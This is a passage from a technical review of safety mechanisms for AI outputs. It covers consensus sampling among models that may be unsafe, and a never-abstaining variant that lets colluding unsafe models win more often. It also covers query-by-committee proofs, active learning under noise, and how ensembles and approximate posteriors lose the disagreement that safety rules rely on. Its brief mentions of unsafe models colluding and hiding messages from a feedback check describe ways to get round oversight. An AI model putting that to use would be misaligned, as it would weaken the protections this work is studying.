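Leakage can accumulate in the same way under a similar guarantee defined by Vyas and colleagues, which limits how far a model's output on each prompt may depart from that of a model without access to the copyrighted work. Aloni Cohen proved that for any positive limit, some models satisfy this guarantee and still let a user recover the entire training set with more than 99% probability by asking enough questions. Cohen built these models for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that a consensus sampler would leak its members' secrets. But it shows that a limit on each output is not enough to protect a long conversation or a system that acts thousands of times a day.

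The three researchers also note that the method does not make s of the models safe, and that some harms, such as a pattern of unequal treatment across many people, can occur without any single output being unsafe.

### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) argues that abstention is unacceptable in ordinary work such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which makes the same R attempts but records each rejected output and its chance of acceptance. If every attempt fails, a trace phase selects up to s recorded outputs with the highest chances of acceptance. For each, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest sum.

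The last step can favour an unsafe model that gives its own output a very high probability. In the worked example, u enters the final comparison if at least four of the five rejected outputs were u, counting repeats separately. It then wins, because Model 3 gives it a probability of 1. This happens about 1.7% of the time, or in roughly a third of the cases where the original algorithm would have abstained. If the three models never produce the same output, consensus sampling always abstains, while the variant still has five rejected outputs, each with zero chance of acceptance. If it picks two of them at random for the final comparison, and the unsafe model gives its output a higher probability than the safe models give theirs, it returns the unsafe model's output 56% of the time, compared with a third for plain averaging.

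The risk bound therefore has a second term, (1 − Z)ᴿ multiplied by the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe output. The paper treats this term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But if Z is one in a million and R is 100 attempts, the algorithm reaches the trace phase 99.99% of the time, and the safe models' low risk no longer limits the risk of the result.

The paper's experiments simulated unsafe models by perturbing probabilities derived from real language models, and recorded which kind of model each answer came from. The shares from unsafe models below equal 100% minus the sum of the two reported figures.

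| Setting | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Safe majority | Reliable variant | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable variant | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

In both settings, a larger share of the variant's answers comes from safe models, which is an advantage for a user who must have an answer. But the variant also roughly doubles the share of all prompts that get an answer from an unsafe model. These figures do not measure harm directly, since an unsafe model can produce a harmless answer.

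*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a compromise in which a coin flip after R failures decides between abstaining and entering the trace phase. A separate feedback procedure excludes models that gave high probability to outputs later judged unsafe, and about 90% of the models it flagged in the simulations were unsafe. The procedure depends on someone recognizing the harm, which may never happen with a well-hidden message. If a person is available, passing them the prompt after R failures would also avoid leaving it unanswered, and the original bound would still apply to everything the committee returns.

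## The proof behind query by committee and its demand for exact sampling

The bounds for finite committees and for consensus sampling take the members as given and assume that at least one of them is good. The original query by committee algorithm draws its members at random from the version space, and its guarantee relies on this sampling. For suitable problems, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. Ten training runs of a neural network are not random draws from the version space, so it matters which parts of the proof depend on such draws.

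### Locating a threshold

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, reasoned that the best query splits the remaining hypotheses (the version space) evenly, by prior weight, between positive and negative predictions. The true label then eliminates half of that weight, a gain of one bit of information. But calculating the split is usually impractical, and a training run typically produces a single hypothesis, which reveals little about the rest. They therefore proposed drawing a committee of an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space and querying an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative. As the committee grows, its queries come closer to halving the version space exactly.

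The simplest illustration in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, by Freund, Seung and colleagues, is the high-low game. A hidden threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a number is labelled yes if it lies above the threshold. The version space is the interval between the largest number labelled no and the smallest labelled yes. If the learner gets labels for random numbers, fewer and fewer land inside this interval, and the error falls only in proportion to one over the number of labels. Querying the midpoint halves the error each time. They calculated that a committee of two does nearly as well, gaining about 0.84 bits per query.

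The same paper shows that gaining information from every query does not guarantee a low error. Suppose the inputs are split equally between two games, each with its own threshold. A learner that invents its own questions can keep bisecting the first threshold forever, gaining a full bit each time but learning nothing about the second. Its error never falls below one sixth. A committee avoids this problem if it picks its queries from the stream of inputs that the learner will be tested on, because once the first threshold is nearly settled, the members disagree almost only about the second.

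### The theorem for two members

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed a committee of two in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. For each input in the stream, the learner draws two fresh hypotheses from the version space, each with probability proportional to its prior weight. If they disagree, it queries the label and removes every hypothesis that the label contradicts; otherwise it moves on to the next input. After a long enough run of agreements, it stops learning and predicts with random draws from the final version space.

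The proof compares the information in all the labels with the information gained per query. A set of hypotheses with VC dimension d (the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way) can label the m inputs in the stream in at most about (em/d)^d ways. All m labels together therefore carry only about d log₂(em/d) bits, which grows logarithmically with m. The theorem assumes that each query gains at least g bits on average, whatever happened before. The queried labels can't carry more information than all the labels together, so queries must become rare as m grows.

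With d = 10 and g = 0.672, for example, the proof limits queries to about 590 in the first million inputs and about 920 in the first billion. The gaps between queries grow exponentially, and a long gap shows that two randomly drawn hypotheses seldom disagree. The last step equates their disagreement rate with the error rate, which is possible because the true hypothesis is also a random draw from the same distribution.

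The full theorem has large constants. With the same values of d and g, it limits the learner to about 3,700 labels and 83 million unlabelled inputs for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Reducing the error to 0.1% raises the limit on labels to only about 4,100, but the learner may have to examine a billion inputs. With random labelling, the same reduction in error requires roughly ten times as many labels.

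The theorem applies only where a positive g exists, and Freund and colleagues proved that one exists for perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and output yes if the total is positive. Seung and colleagues had earlier obtained the exponential rate for perceptrons with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. The 1997 proof requires the prior and the inputs to be close to uniform, and an initial phase of random labelling that confines the remaining weight vectors to a cone around some common direction. The 0.672 bits comes from a related problem with a simpler geometry, and for perceptrons the proof multiplies it by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the dimension unless the cone is narrow. In ten dimensions, with uniform distributions, the guaranteed gain is half of 0.672 bits only if all remaining vectors lie within about ten degrees of the common direction.

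The conference paper claimed that the result also covers neural networks with smooth activation functions, because a network's output is approximately linear in its weights close to the true ones. This argument applies only after the labels have confined the version space to that neighbourhood, and not earlier, when networks that fit the labels in very different ways remain possible. The longer 1997 article leaves classes other than perceptrons as an open question.

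### How the proof depends on exact draws

The theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise, that the true hypothesis comes from a prior the learner knows, that the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, and that the learner can sample exactly from the version space. Freund and colleagues called the assumption of a realizable, noiseless rule their "main unrealistic assumption". For a committee of neural networks, exact sampling is at least as demanding an assumption.

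Suppose hypotheses with a share F of the posterior weight label an input positive. Two independent draws from the posterior disagree on that input with probability 2F(1 − F). The true hypothesis has the same distribution as a draw, so a single committee member errs with the same probability. A committee needs this link between disagreement and error, which holds on every input, but only on average over the hypotheses that might be true.

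Even exact draws can agree on a wrong answer. Two members do so with probability F(1 − F), half as often as they disagree. For k members the probability is F^k(1 − F) + (1 − F)^k F. With ten members this is at most about 3.5%, whatever F is. Getting the worst case below one in a million would take roughly 370,000 members. Exact sampling therefore gives some coverage, but with a small committee that coverage is weak against rare disasters.

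The link breaks entirely if the sampler never visits one region of the version space. Suppose a special symbol replaces 5% of the inputs in the high-low game, and the right answer for it is yes. Each hypothesis then consists of a threshold and an answer for the symbol, and hypotheses that answer no have 90% of the prior weight. Two exact draws disagree on the symbol 18% of the time. Each input therefore has a 0.9% chance of being the symbol and producing a disagreement, so the learner usually queries the symbol within a few hundred inputs. That one label removes every hypothesis that answers no.

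Now suppose the sampler only returns hypotheses that answer no for the symbol. The learner still locates the threshold, because the labels it uses to do so are consistent with either answer for the symbol. But the committee members always agree on the symbol, so the learner never queries it. With a target error of 0.1%, 95% confidence and 20 queries so far, the algorithm stops after about 10,300 agreements in a row, with an error of at least 5%. With exact draws, the chance of such a run while the symbol was still unsettled would be less than one in 10⁴⁰. More members or more unlabelled inputs would not correct for the faulty sampler, but a single label for the symbol would reveal the problem.

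A sampler that visits a region too rarely does much less damage than one that never visits it. Freund and colleagues proved that the learner can use a wrong prior as long as no set of hypotheses has a true probability more than λ times its assumed probability. The required number of unlabelled inputs then grows roughly with λ², and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of λ. If 1% of the hypotheses returned by the sampler in the example answered yes, instead of 10%, the learner would still query the symbol after about a thousand inputs on average. The result doesn't apply when the sampler never visits a region of nonzero true probability, because no finite λ meets the condition.

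One remedy is to query some inputs even when the members agree. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that a learner converges to the best hypothesis in a finite set if its query probability never falls below a fixed minimum. The learner weights each label by the inverse of its query probability, as in label-efficient prediction, and must be able to find the hypothesis that best fits the weighted labels. With a minimum of 1%, the learner in the example would get a label for the symbol about once in 2,000 inputs. This would eventually correct the error, but until then the learner would give wrong answers for the symbol without warning.

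### Drawing hypotheses in practice

The obvious way to sample exactly is to draw hypotheses from the prior until one fits all the labels. After 30 queries that each yield one bit, only about one draw in a billion fits. *Query by committee, linear separation and random walks* (1999) notes that this method takes exponential time and proposes random walks instead. For linear separators, which are rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, the version space is convex and therefore connected, so a walk that starts anywhere inside can reach every part.

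Nobody had implemented query by committee in its original form when Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby published *Query By Committee Made Real*. The paper reduces the dimension of the sampling problem. A linear hypothesis's predictions on the labelled inputs and the current one depend only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the space those inputs span. After k queries, this space has at most k + 1 dimensions, however many the inputs have. The paper proves that, under a uniform prior, drawing from the slice of the version space that lies in this smaller space gives each predicted label the same probability as drawing from the whole version space. The calculation needs only inner products between inputs, so it also works with kernels, functions that let a linear method produce curved boundaries.

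They drew from the slice with a random walk called hit-and-run. Each step picks a random direction, follows the line through the current point in that direction, and jumps to a random point on the part of the line inside the slice. After enough steps, the position is close to a uniform draw. The number of steps the proofs require grows as the cube of the dimension, with very large constants. In their experiment on telling male from female faces, 140 labels could give 141 dimensions, whose cube is about 2.8 million. They used between a few hundred and a few thousand steps and relied on the results to show that this was enough. The method needed fewer labels than a standard classifier trained on random examples, but good average accuracy doesn't show that the walk had reached every region of the slice.

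The neural network weights that fit a set of labels do not generally form a convex set, so a sampler can stay in one part of the set without its output revealing that other parts exist. The theorems about hit-and-run do not apply to such non-convex sets.

### Comparing all the remaining hypotheses

Disagreement-based active learning avoids sampling by considering every remaining hypothesis. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of these hypotheses differ. The noiseless method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner queries only inputs in this region. It applies the unanimity rule of Li and colleagues to inputs from a fixed distribution. The method needs no prior and never misses a region of disagreement, but the learner must be able to check whether any two hypotheses in a possibly enormous set disagree on an input.

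A single wrong label can make this method fail. If the label at 0.5 in the high-low game is wrong, the learner discards the half that contains the true threshold and makes all its later queries in the other half. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) point out that active learners also tend to query inputs with noisy labels, because the most informative inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where labels are often least reliable.

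Their algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), makes no assumption about where the noise comes from. The best hypothesis in the set may have any error rate η, and A² aims to find one with error at most η + ε. In each round, it labels random inputs from the disagreement region and uses them to calculate upper and lower bounds on each remaining hypothesis's error there. It discards each hypothesis whose lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound, and continues until the region has shrunk by at least half, then starts again in the smaller region.

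A² can ignore inputs outside the region because all the survivors give the same answers there, so those inputs can't affect which survivor is best. The survivors may all be wrong there, and A² would still never query those inputs. Like the regret bounds for a finite committee, its guarantee doesn't rule out errors that all the candidates share.

The number of labels A² needs depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks. Hanneke's *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* gave the first general upper bound on this number, using a quantity called the disagreement coefficient, θ. Its definition uses the set of hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs. θ is the smallest number such that, for every r, the inputs on which at least one hypothesis in this set differs from the best one make up at most a fraction θr of all inputs. *Rates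 of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes θ as characterizing the worst-case rates of A².

For a threshold on a line, the hypotheses within r of the best one lie on either side of it and together disagree with it on at most a fraction 2r of the inputs, so θ is at most 2. At the opposite extreme is a problem from Sayedi and colleagues in which each hypothesis labels exactly one of 1,024 strings positive. If all strings are equally likely, any two hypotheses differ on only two strings, but every string is one on which some hypotheses differ, so θ is 512. A method that queries throughout the disagreement region saves almost no labels here. The lecture slides *Active Learning* give a geometric version, in which each of many lines cuts off a different small arc of a circle and the learner must rule the lines out one by one.

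A committee of two behaves differently on the strings. Two random hypotheses agree on 99.8% of inputs, so with a target error of 0.5% the committee soon stops, probably without finding the string whose answer is yes. The 1997 theorem allows this because it limits only the average error, so it offers no protection if that string marks a disaster.

### The price of noise

For thresholds, A² keeps the exponential saving as long as η is below ε/16. Once η exceeds ε, the number of labels it needs grows roughly as η²/ε². An earlier result by Kääriäinen implies that no active learner can avoid this growth in general, and Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened the lower bound to order dη²/ε² for a set of VC dimension d. Ordinary learning from randomly drawn examples needs on the order of dη/ε² labels, so active learning can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/η in the worst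 case.

Ignoring constants, with d = 10, η = 5% and ε = 1%, the two formulas give 250 and 5,000 labels. Reducing ε to 0.1% raises them to 25,000 and 500,000. Without noise, a committee of two would need only a few hundred extra labels for the same improvement in accuracy. Noise here can come from the limits of the model class as well as from careless labelling. If realizability fails and the best available network errs on 5% of inputs, η is 5% even if every label is correct.

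Beygelzimer and colleagues also observed in 2009 that algorithms with such guarantees had not yet found practical use. These algorithms typically have to list every hypothesis, which is intractable for most hypothesis sets of interest, and their error bounds are often so loose that they request far more labels than necessary.

### Fixed distributions and worst-case sequences

All these label counts hold only if inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution. In the high-low game, an adversary could present the midpoint of the remaining interval in every round and choose whichever label contradicts the learner's prediction, so the learner would err every time. The halving algorithm's limit of log₂ N mistakes doesn't help, because N, the number of possible thresholds, is infinite. The adversary's inputs get ever closer to the threshold, and a fixed distribution rarely produces such inputs.

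A learner that invents its own questions still needs a sample of inputs. Freund and colleagues describe a result of Eisenberg and Rivest that applies to a broad family of problems. It shows that a learner that sees only a few labelled inputs, chosen by itself or at random, can't notice small changes in the true rule and the input distribution. An adversary can choose changes that greatly increase the learner's error without changing its hypothesis. A stream of unlabelled inputs shows the learner where accuracy matters, but only while later inputs resemble the stream.

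A distribution shift would leave the link between disagreement and error intact if the draws were exact. Suppose the learner has narrowed the threshold to an interval of length 0.003. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a randomly drawn threshold misclassifies 0.1% of them, and two draws disagree equally often. If all later inputs fall evenly within the interval, both rates rise to one third, so the loss of accuracy shows up as more disagreement. With exact draws, the two rates stay equal as long as whoever chooses the inputs knows no more about the true threshold than can be learned from the labels.

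The hypotheses that survive A² lack this property. Without noise, a label that contradicts a hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is wrong whatever the input distribution, so eliminating it remains valid after a shift. With noise, A² discards hypotheses because they make more errors on the original inputs, and one of these hypotheses may be the only one that is right on the new inputs. The remaining hypotheses can then agree on a wrong answer where a discarded one would have disagreed.

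## How approximate posteriors and ensembles depart from the exact posterior

The proof behind query by committee requires exact draws from the posterior, which nobody can make for a large neural network. Practitioners instead fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, train several networks from random starts, or run a sampler for as long as is practical. For querying, the most serious errors are those that make committee members agree where exact draws would disagree.

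### Why variational inference drops modes

Variational inference (also called variational Bayes) measures how close an approximation is to the posterior by reverse relative entropy, which is the average, over draws from the approximation, of the log ratio of the approximation's density to the posterior's. This measure therefore heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only slightly penalizes leaving out a region where the posterior has plenty.

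When a posterior over one weight is an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, centred at −5 and 5, a single Gaussian fitted by minimizing its KL divergence from the posterior matches one mode and drops the other. A unit-variance Gaussian at 5 has twice the posterior's density there, so its divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A Gaussian centred at 0 has to put much of its probability between the modes, and the best one, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, has a divergence of about 3.3 nats.

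Ten exact draws from this posterior all fall on the same side of zero about once in 500 tries, whereas ten draws from the Gaussian fitted at 5 include at least one below zero only about three times in a million. The penalty for leaving out a smaller mode is even lower. It is only 0.01 nats for a mode with 1% of the posterior weight, even if that mode contains the only hypothesis that predicts a danger.

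Averaging over the exact posterior instead reverses the ranking. The Gaussian at 5 then has a divergence of about 24 nats, compared with 0.94 for the best broad Gaussian. But calculating that average requires the exact posterior, which the method is supposed to replace.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

An approximation can also go wrong without missing a separate mode. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied two popular methods in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each prediction and treats the resulting networks as draws from a posterior.

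ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer of these units, the variance of a dropout prediction between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. For mean-field Gaussians in the same kind of network, a similar limit applies on certain lines. For example, if two points lie on a line through the origin, the variance at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both is at most the sum of their variances. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, it can't exceed about 0.14 anywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap.

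The limit comes from treating the weights as independent. The variances from the output weights then add up, and each is a convex function of the input, so their sum can't peak between two inputs. Correlated weights could produce such a peak.

The exact posterior is less certain between clusters of data than at them. Foong and colleagues compared both approximate methods with a long-run sampler and with exact inference in the corresponding neural-network Gaussian process. The sampler and the Gaussian process gave nearly the same results, and both were much less certain between the clusters. The approximations were often overconfident there by a factor of ten.

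A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle, because some setting of either approximation can reproduce any continuous pattern of means and variances. But the fitting procedure didn't reach such settings, and even when Foong and colleagues started it from one, it moved away and lost the extra uncertainty.

Foong and colleagues then tested how this affected querying on a naval propulsion dataset with 14 input variables. Each learner began with five random labels and then requested 50 more, each time for the point with the highest variance. With one hidden layer, the Gaussian process reached an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when it labelled random points. Mean-field inference did worse by querying than by labelling random points, with an error of 0.94 compared with 0.15, and so did dropout, with 0.69 compared with 0.22. An error of 0.94 is nearly as bad as always predicting the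 average. The mean-field learner requested no labels from many clusters, including all those nearest the centre. With four layers, querying was no longer harmful, but it reduced the error by at most 0.02. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had seen the approximations fail on it, so the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are. It supports Kosoy's suggestion of using a neural-network Gaussian process, for problems small enough to allow the matrix algebra.

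### Where random starts lead

Training from several random starts can reach modes that a single fitted Gaussian misses. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks from independent runs with networks sampled around a single run. Different weights can produce the same function, so the paper counted two solutions as different modes only if their predictions differed. Networks from independent runs had almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed on far more labels than networks sampled around a single run. Random starting weights contributed more to these differences than the random order of the data.

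On unfamiliar inputs, networks from independent runs disagreed much more than networks taken from a single run. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10, showed them photographs of house numbers, and measured the divergence among five networks, which is zero if all give the same probabilities. It was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for draws from the simplest Gaussian fitted around one run. Even independent runs disagreed less than networks with unrelated errors would. At 90% accuracy in ten classes, two networks with unrelated errors would give different labels on about 19% of images.

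The share of ensemble members that reach a mode need not match the mode's posterior weight, so a diverse ensemble is not necessarily a sample from the posterior. Suppose the mode at −5 in the earlier example has only 1% of the weight. Each member starts at a random point, drawn from a unit Gaussian around zero, and climbs steadily towards higher posterior density. Nearly a third of the members end at −5. Ten members all miss it about 2% of the time, compared with 90% for ten exact posterior draws. But if the starting points centre on 3 instead of zero, ten members all miss it more than 99% of the time. Random starts can therefore cover an unlikely hypothesis much better or much worse than exact sampling does, depending on a starting distribution chosen without regard to the data.

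*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) notes that a deep ensemble corresponds to a variational approximation built from distributions that put all their probability on a single point. This gives the ensemble a Bayesian interpretation but doesn't show that the approximation is close. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) says the main drawback of deep ensembles is that they don't estimate the uncertainty around each mode. Combining ensembles with methods such as dropout can capture some of that uncertainty, and the 2022 paper found that such combinations approximated the posterior more accurately than plain ensembles in a number of tests. A more accurate approximation may not improve predictions, however. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large plain ensembles generally did as well as ensembles of Bayesian networks, or better,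 on data similar to the training data.

### Comparison with a long-run sampler

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. Each slide ends at a new set of weights, which the algorithm accepts or rejects by a rule that makes the samples follow the exact posterior in the long run. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied HMC to a 20-layer image network on CIFAR10, using 512 specialized processors. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, each using all 40,960 training images. They kept 720 samples from three independent chains, which took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Four years later, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* still described this study as the largest of its kind.

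The study allowed a direct comparison between methods that need less computation and HMC, which is close to the exact posterior. The table shows how often each method's most probable label matched HMC's, and the distance between their predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. SGLD and cyclical SGHMC are samplers that add noise to ordinary training and use small batches of data. The corrupted images have added noise, blur and similar defects.

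| Method | Same label | Distance | Same label, corrupted images | Distance, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
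| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The ensemble is clearly closer to HMC than mean-field inference is, and about as close as SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble is closer than SGLD on clean images, but in their figures it is slightly further away. The HMC chains differ from one another, which accounts for part of each method's distance. Every method is further from HMC on corrupted images, and the ensemble's distance nearly doubles.

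These measures leave out disagreement between members, which matters most for a committee. They compare average predictions, and two committees can have the same average even if one is unanimous and the other is split, as with the fair coin and the trick coin. The posterior does contain such splits. On some test images, some samples from a single chain gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. But the comparison doesn't measure whether an ensemble's members split on the same images.

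HMC may also have missed regions of the posterior. The chains gave similar predictions for most test images, but some individual weights clearly differed between chains, and no test can rule out a region that every chain missed. Being closer to the posterior is also not always an advantage when realizability fails, since HMC was less accurate than the ensemble on the corrupted images.

### A small error that never corrects itself

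*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proved that an approximation can stay close to the posterior and still not be good enough for making decisions. Thompson sampling is a method for repeated choices with uncertain rewards. In each round, the learner draws one hypothesis from its posterior, takes the best action under that hypothesis, and updates the posterior with the observed reward. With exact draws, total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds under standard conditions. Phan and colleagues asked whether average regret still shrinks to zero if the approximation stays within a fixed error of the exact posterior in every round. They measured the error with a family of divergences that includes both forms of relative entropy.

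For the reverse form, dropping half of the posterior is enough to cause failure. Suppose a learner considers actions A and B equally likely to be the better one, and its beliefs about B's reward are independent of its beliefs about the difference between the two. Its approximation leaves out every hypothesis under which A is better. As with the two Gaussians, the error is 0.69 nats. The learner then always takes B. B's rewards carry no information about the difference, so the exact posterior still gives A an even chance in the next round, and the error of the same approximation stays at 0.69 nats. If A's reward is actually 0.1 higher per round, the learner loses 100,000 in reward over a million rounds. If the prior gives A only a 1% chance of being better, the error is just 0.01 nats, but the learner still loses the same amount.

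The forward form allows a different failure, in which an approximation keeps giving B a probability of 1% even after the exact posterior has settled on A. The divergence is then only about 0.01 nats, but the learner takes the wrong action in one round out of a hundred forever.

Forced exploration repairs the first failure. The learner takes a random action with a probability that shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that it tries every action infinitely often. A probability of one over the round number works, and causes only about 14 random actions in a million rounds. The exact posterior then concentrates on the best action, and any approximation within a fixed reverse relative entropy of it must do the same. Phan and colleagues also apply this remedy to ensemble sampling, which replaces the posterior with a set of models whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The second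 failure has no such remedy. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024), a later analysis of more structured choices, also starts from the conclusion that bounding one divergence is not enough.

Forced exploration serves the same purpose as the minimum query probability of Beygelzimer and colleagues, which makes a learner request some labels even when its hypotheses agree. But a random action may cause a catastrophe. A learner that can't take that risk would have to query a trusted source in the exploration rounds instead of acting randomly.

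### When every member learns to hedge

The failures described so far come from inaccurate approximations or incomplete training. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, showed that successful training can also remove the disagreement a committee needs. In Young's construction, a hidden coin flip does not affect the labels of familiar inputs, which are always random, so no amount of familiar data reveals how the coin landed. On unfamiliar inputs, the label is yes with probability 0.9 if the coin landed one way and 0.1 if it landed the other.

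The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Here the average prediction for an unfamiliar input is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each of the two hypotheses makes a prediction with an entropy of 0.325 nats, which leaves 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

Young trained small networks on a constant supply of new tasks. Each task had its own hidden coin flip, and the network received 12 familiar labels and had to predict an unfamiliar one. This is amortized inference, in which a network learns once how to turn any dataset of a certain kind into a prediction, without calculating a posterior for each one. The best answer is always 0.5, and all eight ensemble members learned it. Their disagreement, calculated with the same formula, fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after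 30,000, averaged over ten repetitions. The early disagreement came only from the random starting weights, and the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 throughout.

Some exact posterior draws would give yes a probability of 0.9 and others 0.1. Under the minimum rule of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the minima for yes and no would then be 0.1 each, so the learner would query with the remaining probability of 0.8. If eight ensemble members all predict 0.5, the minima sum to one and the learner would never query. Yet queries would be very useful here, because ten labels for unfamiliar inputs would reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.007 nats.

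Young's theorem makes three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the exact Bayesian prediction, and only that prediction minimizes the expected loss over all tasks.
- With enough training, networks from almost all random starts come arbitrarily close to it.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and equals zero when all members agree.

Under these assumptions, disagreement shrinks to zero for any number of members. The third assumption holds for the usual measures. An ordinary deep ensemble doesn't meet the first two, because it trains on one fixed dataset. The training loss doesn't determine predictions for inputs unlike those in the dataset, so members can keep differing on them. The theorem fits networks that train on many tasks and then adapt to a new one from examples in their input.

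### What amortized inference can and can't supply

The same convergence is the main argument for amortized inference. Each of Young's trained networks learned to predict almost exactly what the Bayesian mixture over its training tasks would. If computation keeps growing and training keeps converging, a single network can approach the mixture's prediction, and with it the mixture's small total error. The training tasks take the place of the prior, so realizability now requires that tasks like the real one appear in training. The theorem also assumes convergence without giving a rate, so it doesn't show how much computation a given accuracy would require.

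A network that matches the mixture's average can't distinguish a fair coin from a trick coin, which a cautious learner needs to do. One solution would be to train the network to infer the hidden hypothesis as well as the label. In Young's construction, the network would learn to give each outcome of the coin flip a probability of one half, and to predict 0.9 under one outcome and 0.1 under the other. The minimum rule could then use these separate predictions. This training is possible because the experimenter generates the coin flips and can supply them as targets. Text written by people has no record of the hypotheses that explain it, so a network would have to propose its own and could leave out the true one.

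### Disagreement left over from initialization

The setting of Young's second theorem is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. It covers linear regression with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α and is trained by gradient descent on the same dataset until it fits the data exactly.

Suppose each member of an ensemble is a linear model with two weights, and the only training example involves just the first. Training sets the first weight correctly and leaves the second at its random starting value, which has standard deviation α. On a new input that is zero for the first weight and one for the second, the members' predictions have variance α². The exact posterior variance on that input is τ² if the prior for each weight has standard deviation τ. The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the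 true one, and the same holds for any number of weights. If τ is 1, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the true variance when α is 0.1 and 100 times the true variance when α is 10. Young tested the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, and found a median error of 1.9%.

Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. In this setting, however, disagreement is off by the same factor for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. That is enough to choose the best inputs to label, but not for a safety rule that queries whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold, because the wrong α can make that rule query constantly or never.

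The formula also shows that if α equals τ, the trained members are independent draws from the true posterior. Young credits this mechanism to 2018 work by Osband and colleagues on randomized priors, in which each member starts from its own draw from the prior and stays anchored to it during training. With noisy labels, each member also needs its own random noise added to the labels and a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For a single weight with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation of 2 with noise variance 1, each member ends halfway between its starting weight and its noisy copy of the observation. The members then have a mean of 1 and a variance of one half, the same as the posterior.

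This proof depends on linearity, which keeps the directions that the data determine separate from those they leave undetermined. In a deep network, training changes how the weights interact, so starting weights drawn from the prior won't necessarily become a sample from the posterior. Engineers also depart from the linear setting by choosing the scale of the starting weights to make training work and often stopping before the fit is perfect. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two theorems, but neither theorem covers them.

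### A frequentist case for ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defended ensembles without treating their members as posterior draws. They used the bootstrap, which retrains a model on many randomly reweighted copies of its data to estimate how much the result would vary with different data. They proved that disagreement among the retrained models approaches the true epistemic uncertainty as the dataset grows. They then split this disagreement into parts due to the reweighting and to the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.

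On four image and text datasets, the reweighting part was on average only 0.21 to 0.55 times the size of the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, captured 83% to 94% of the seed part, and therefore roughly 54% to 78% of the whole bootstrap estimate. It also ranked the test points in almost the same order as the seed part did. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they measure the larger part of an asymptotically correct estimate.

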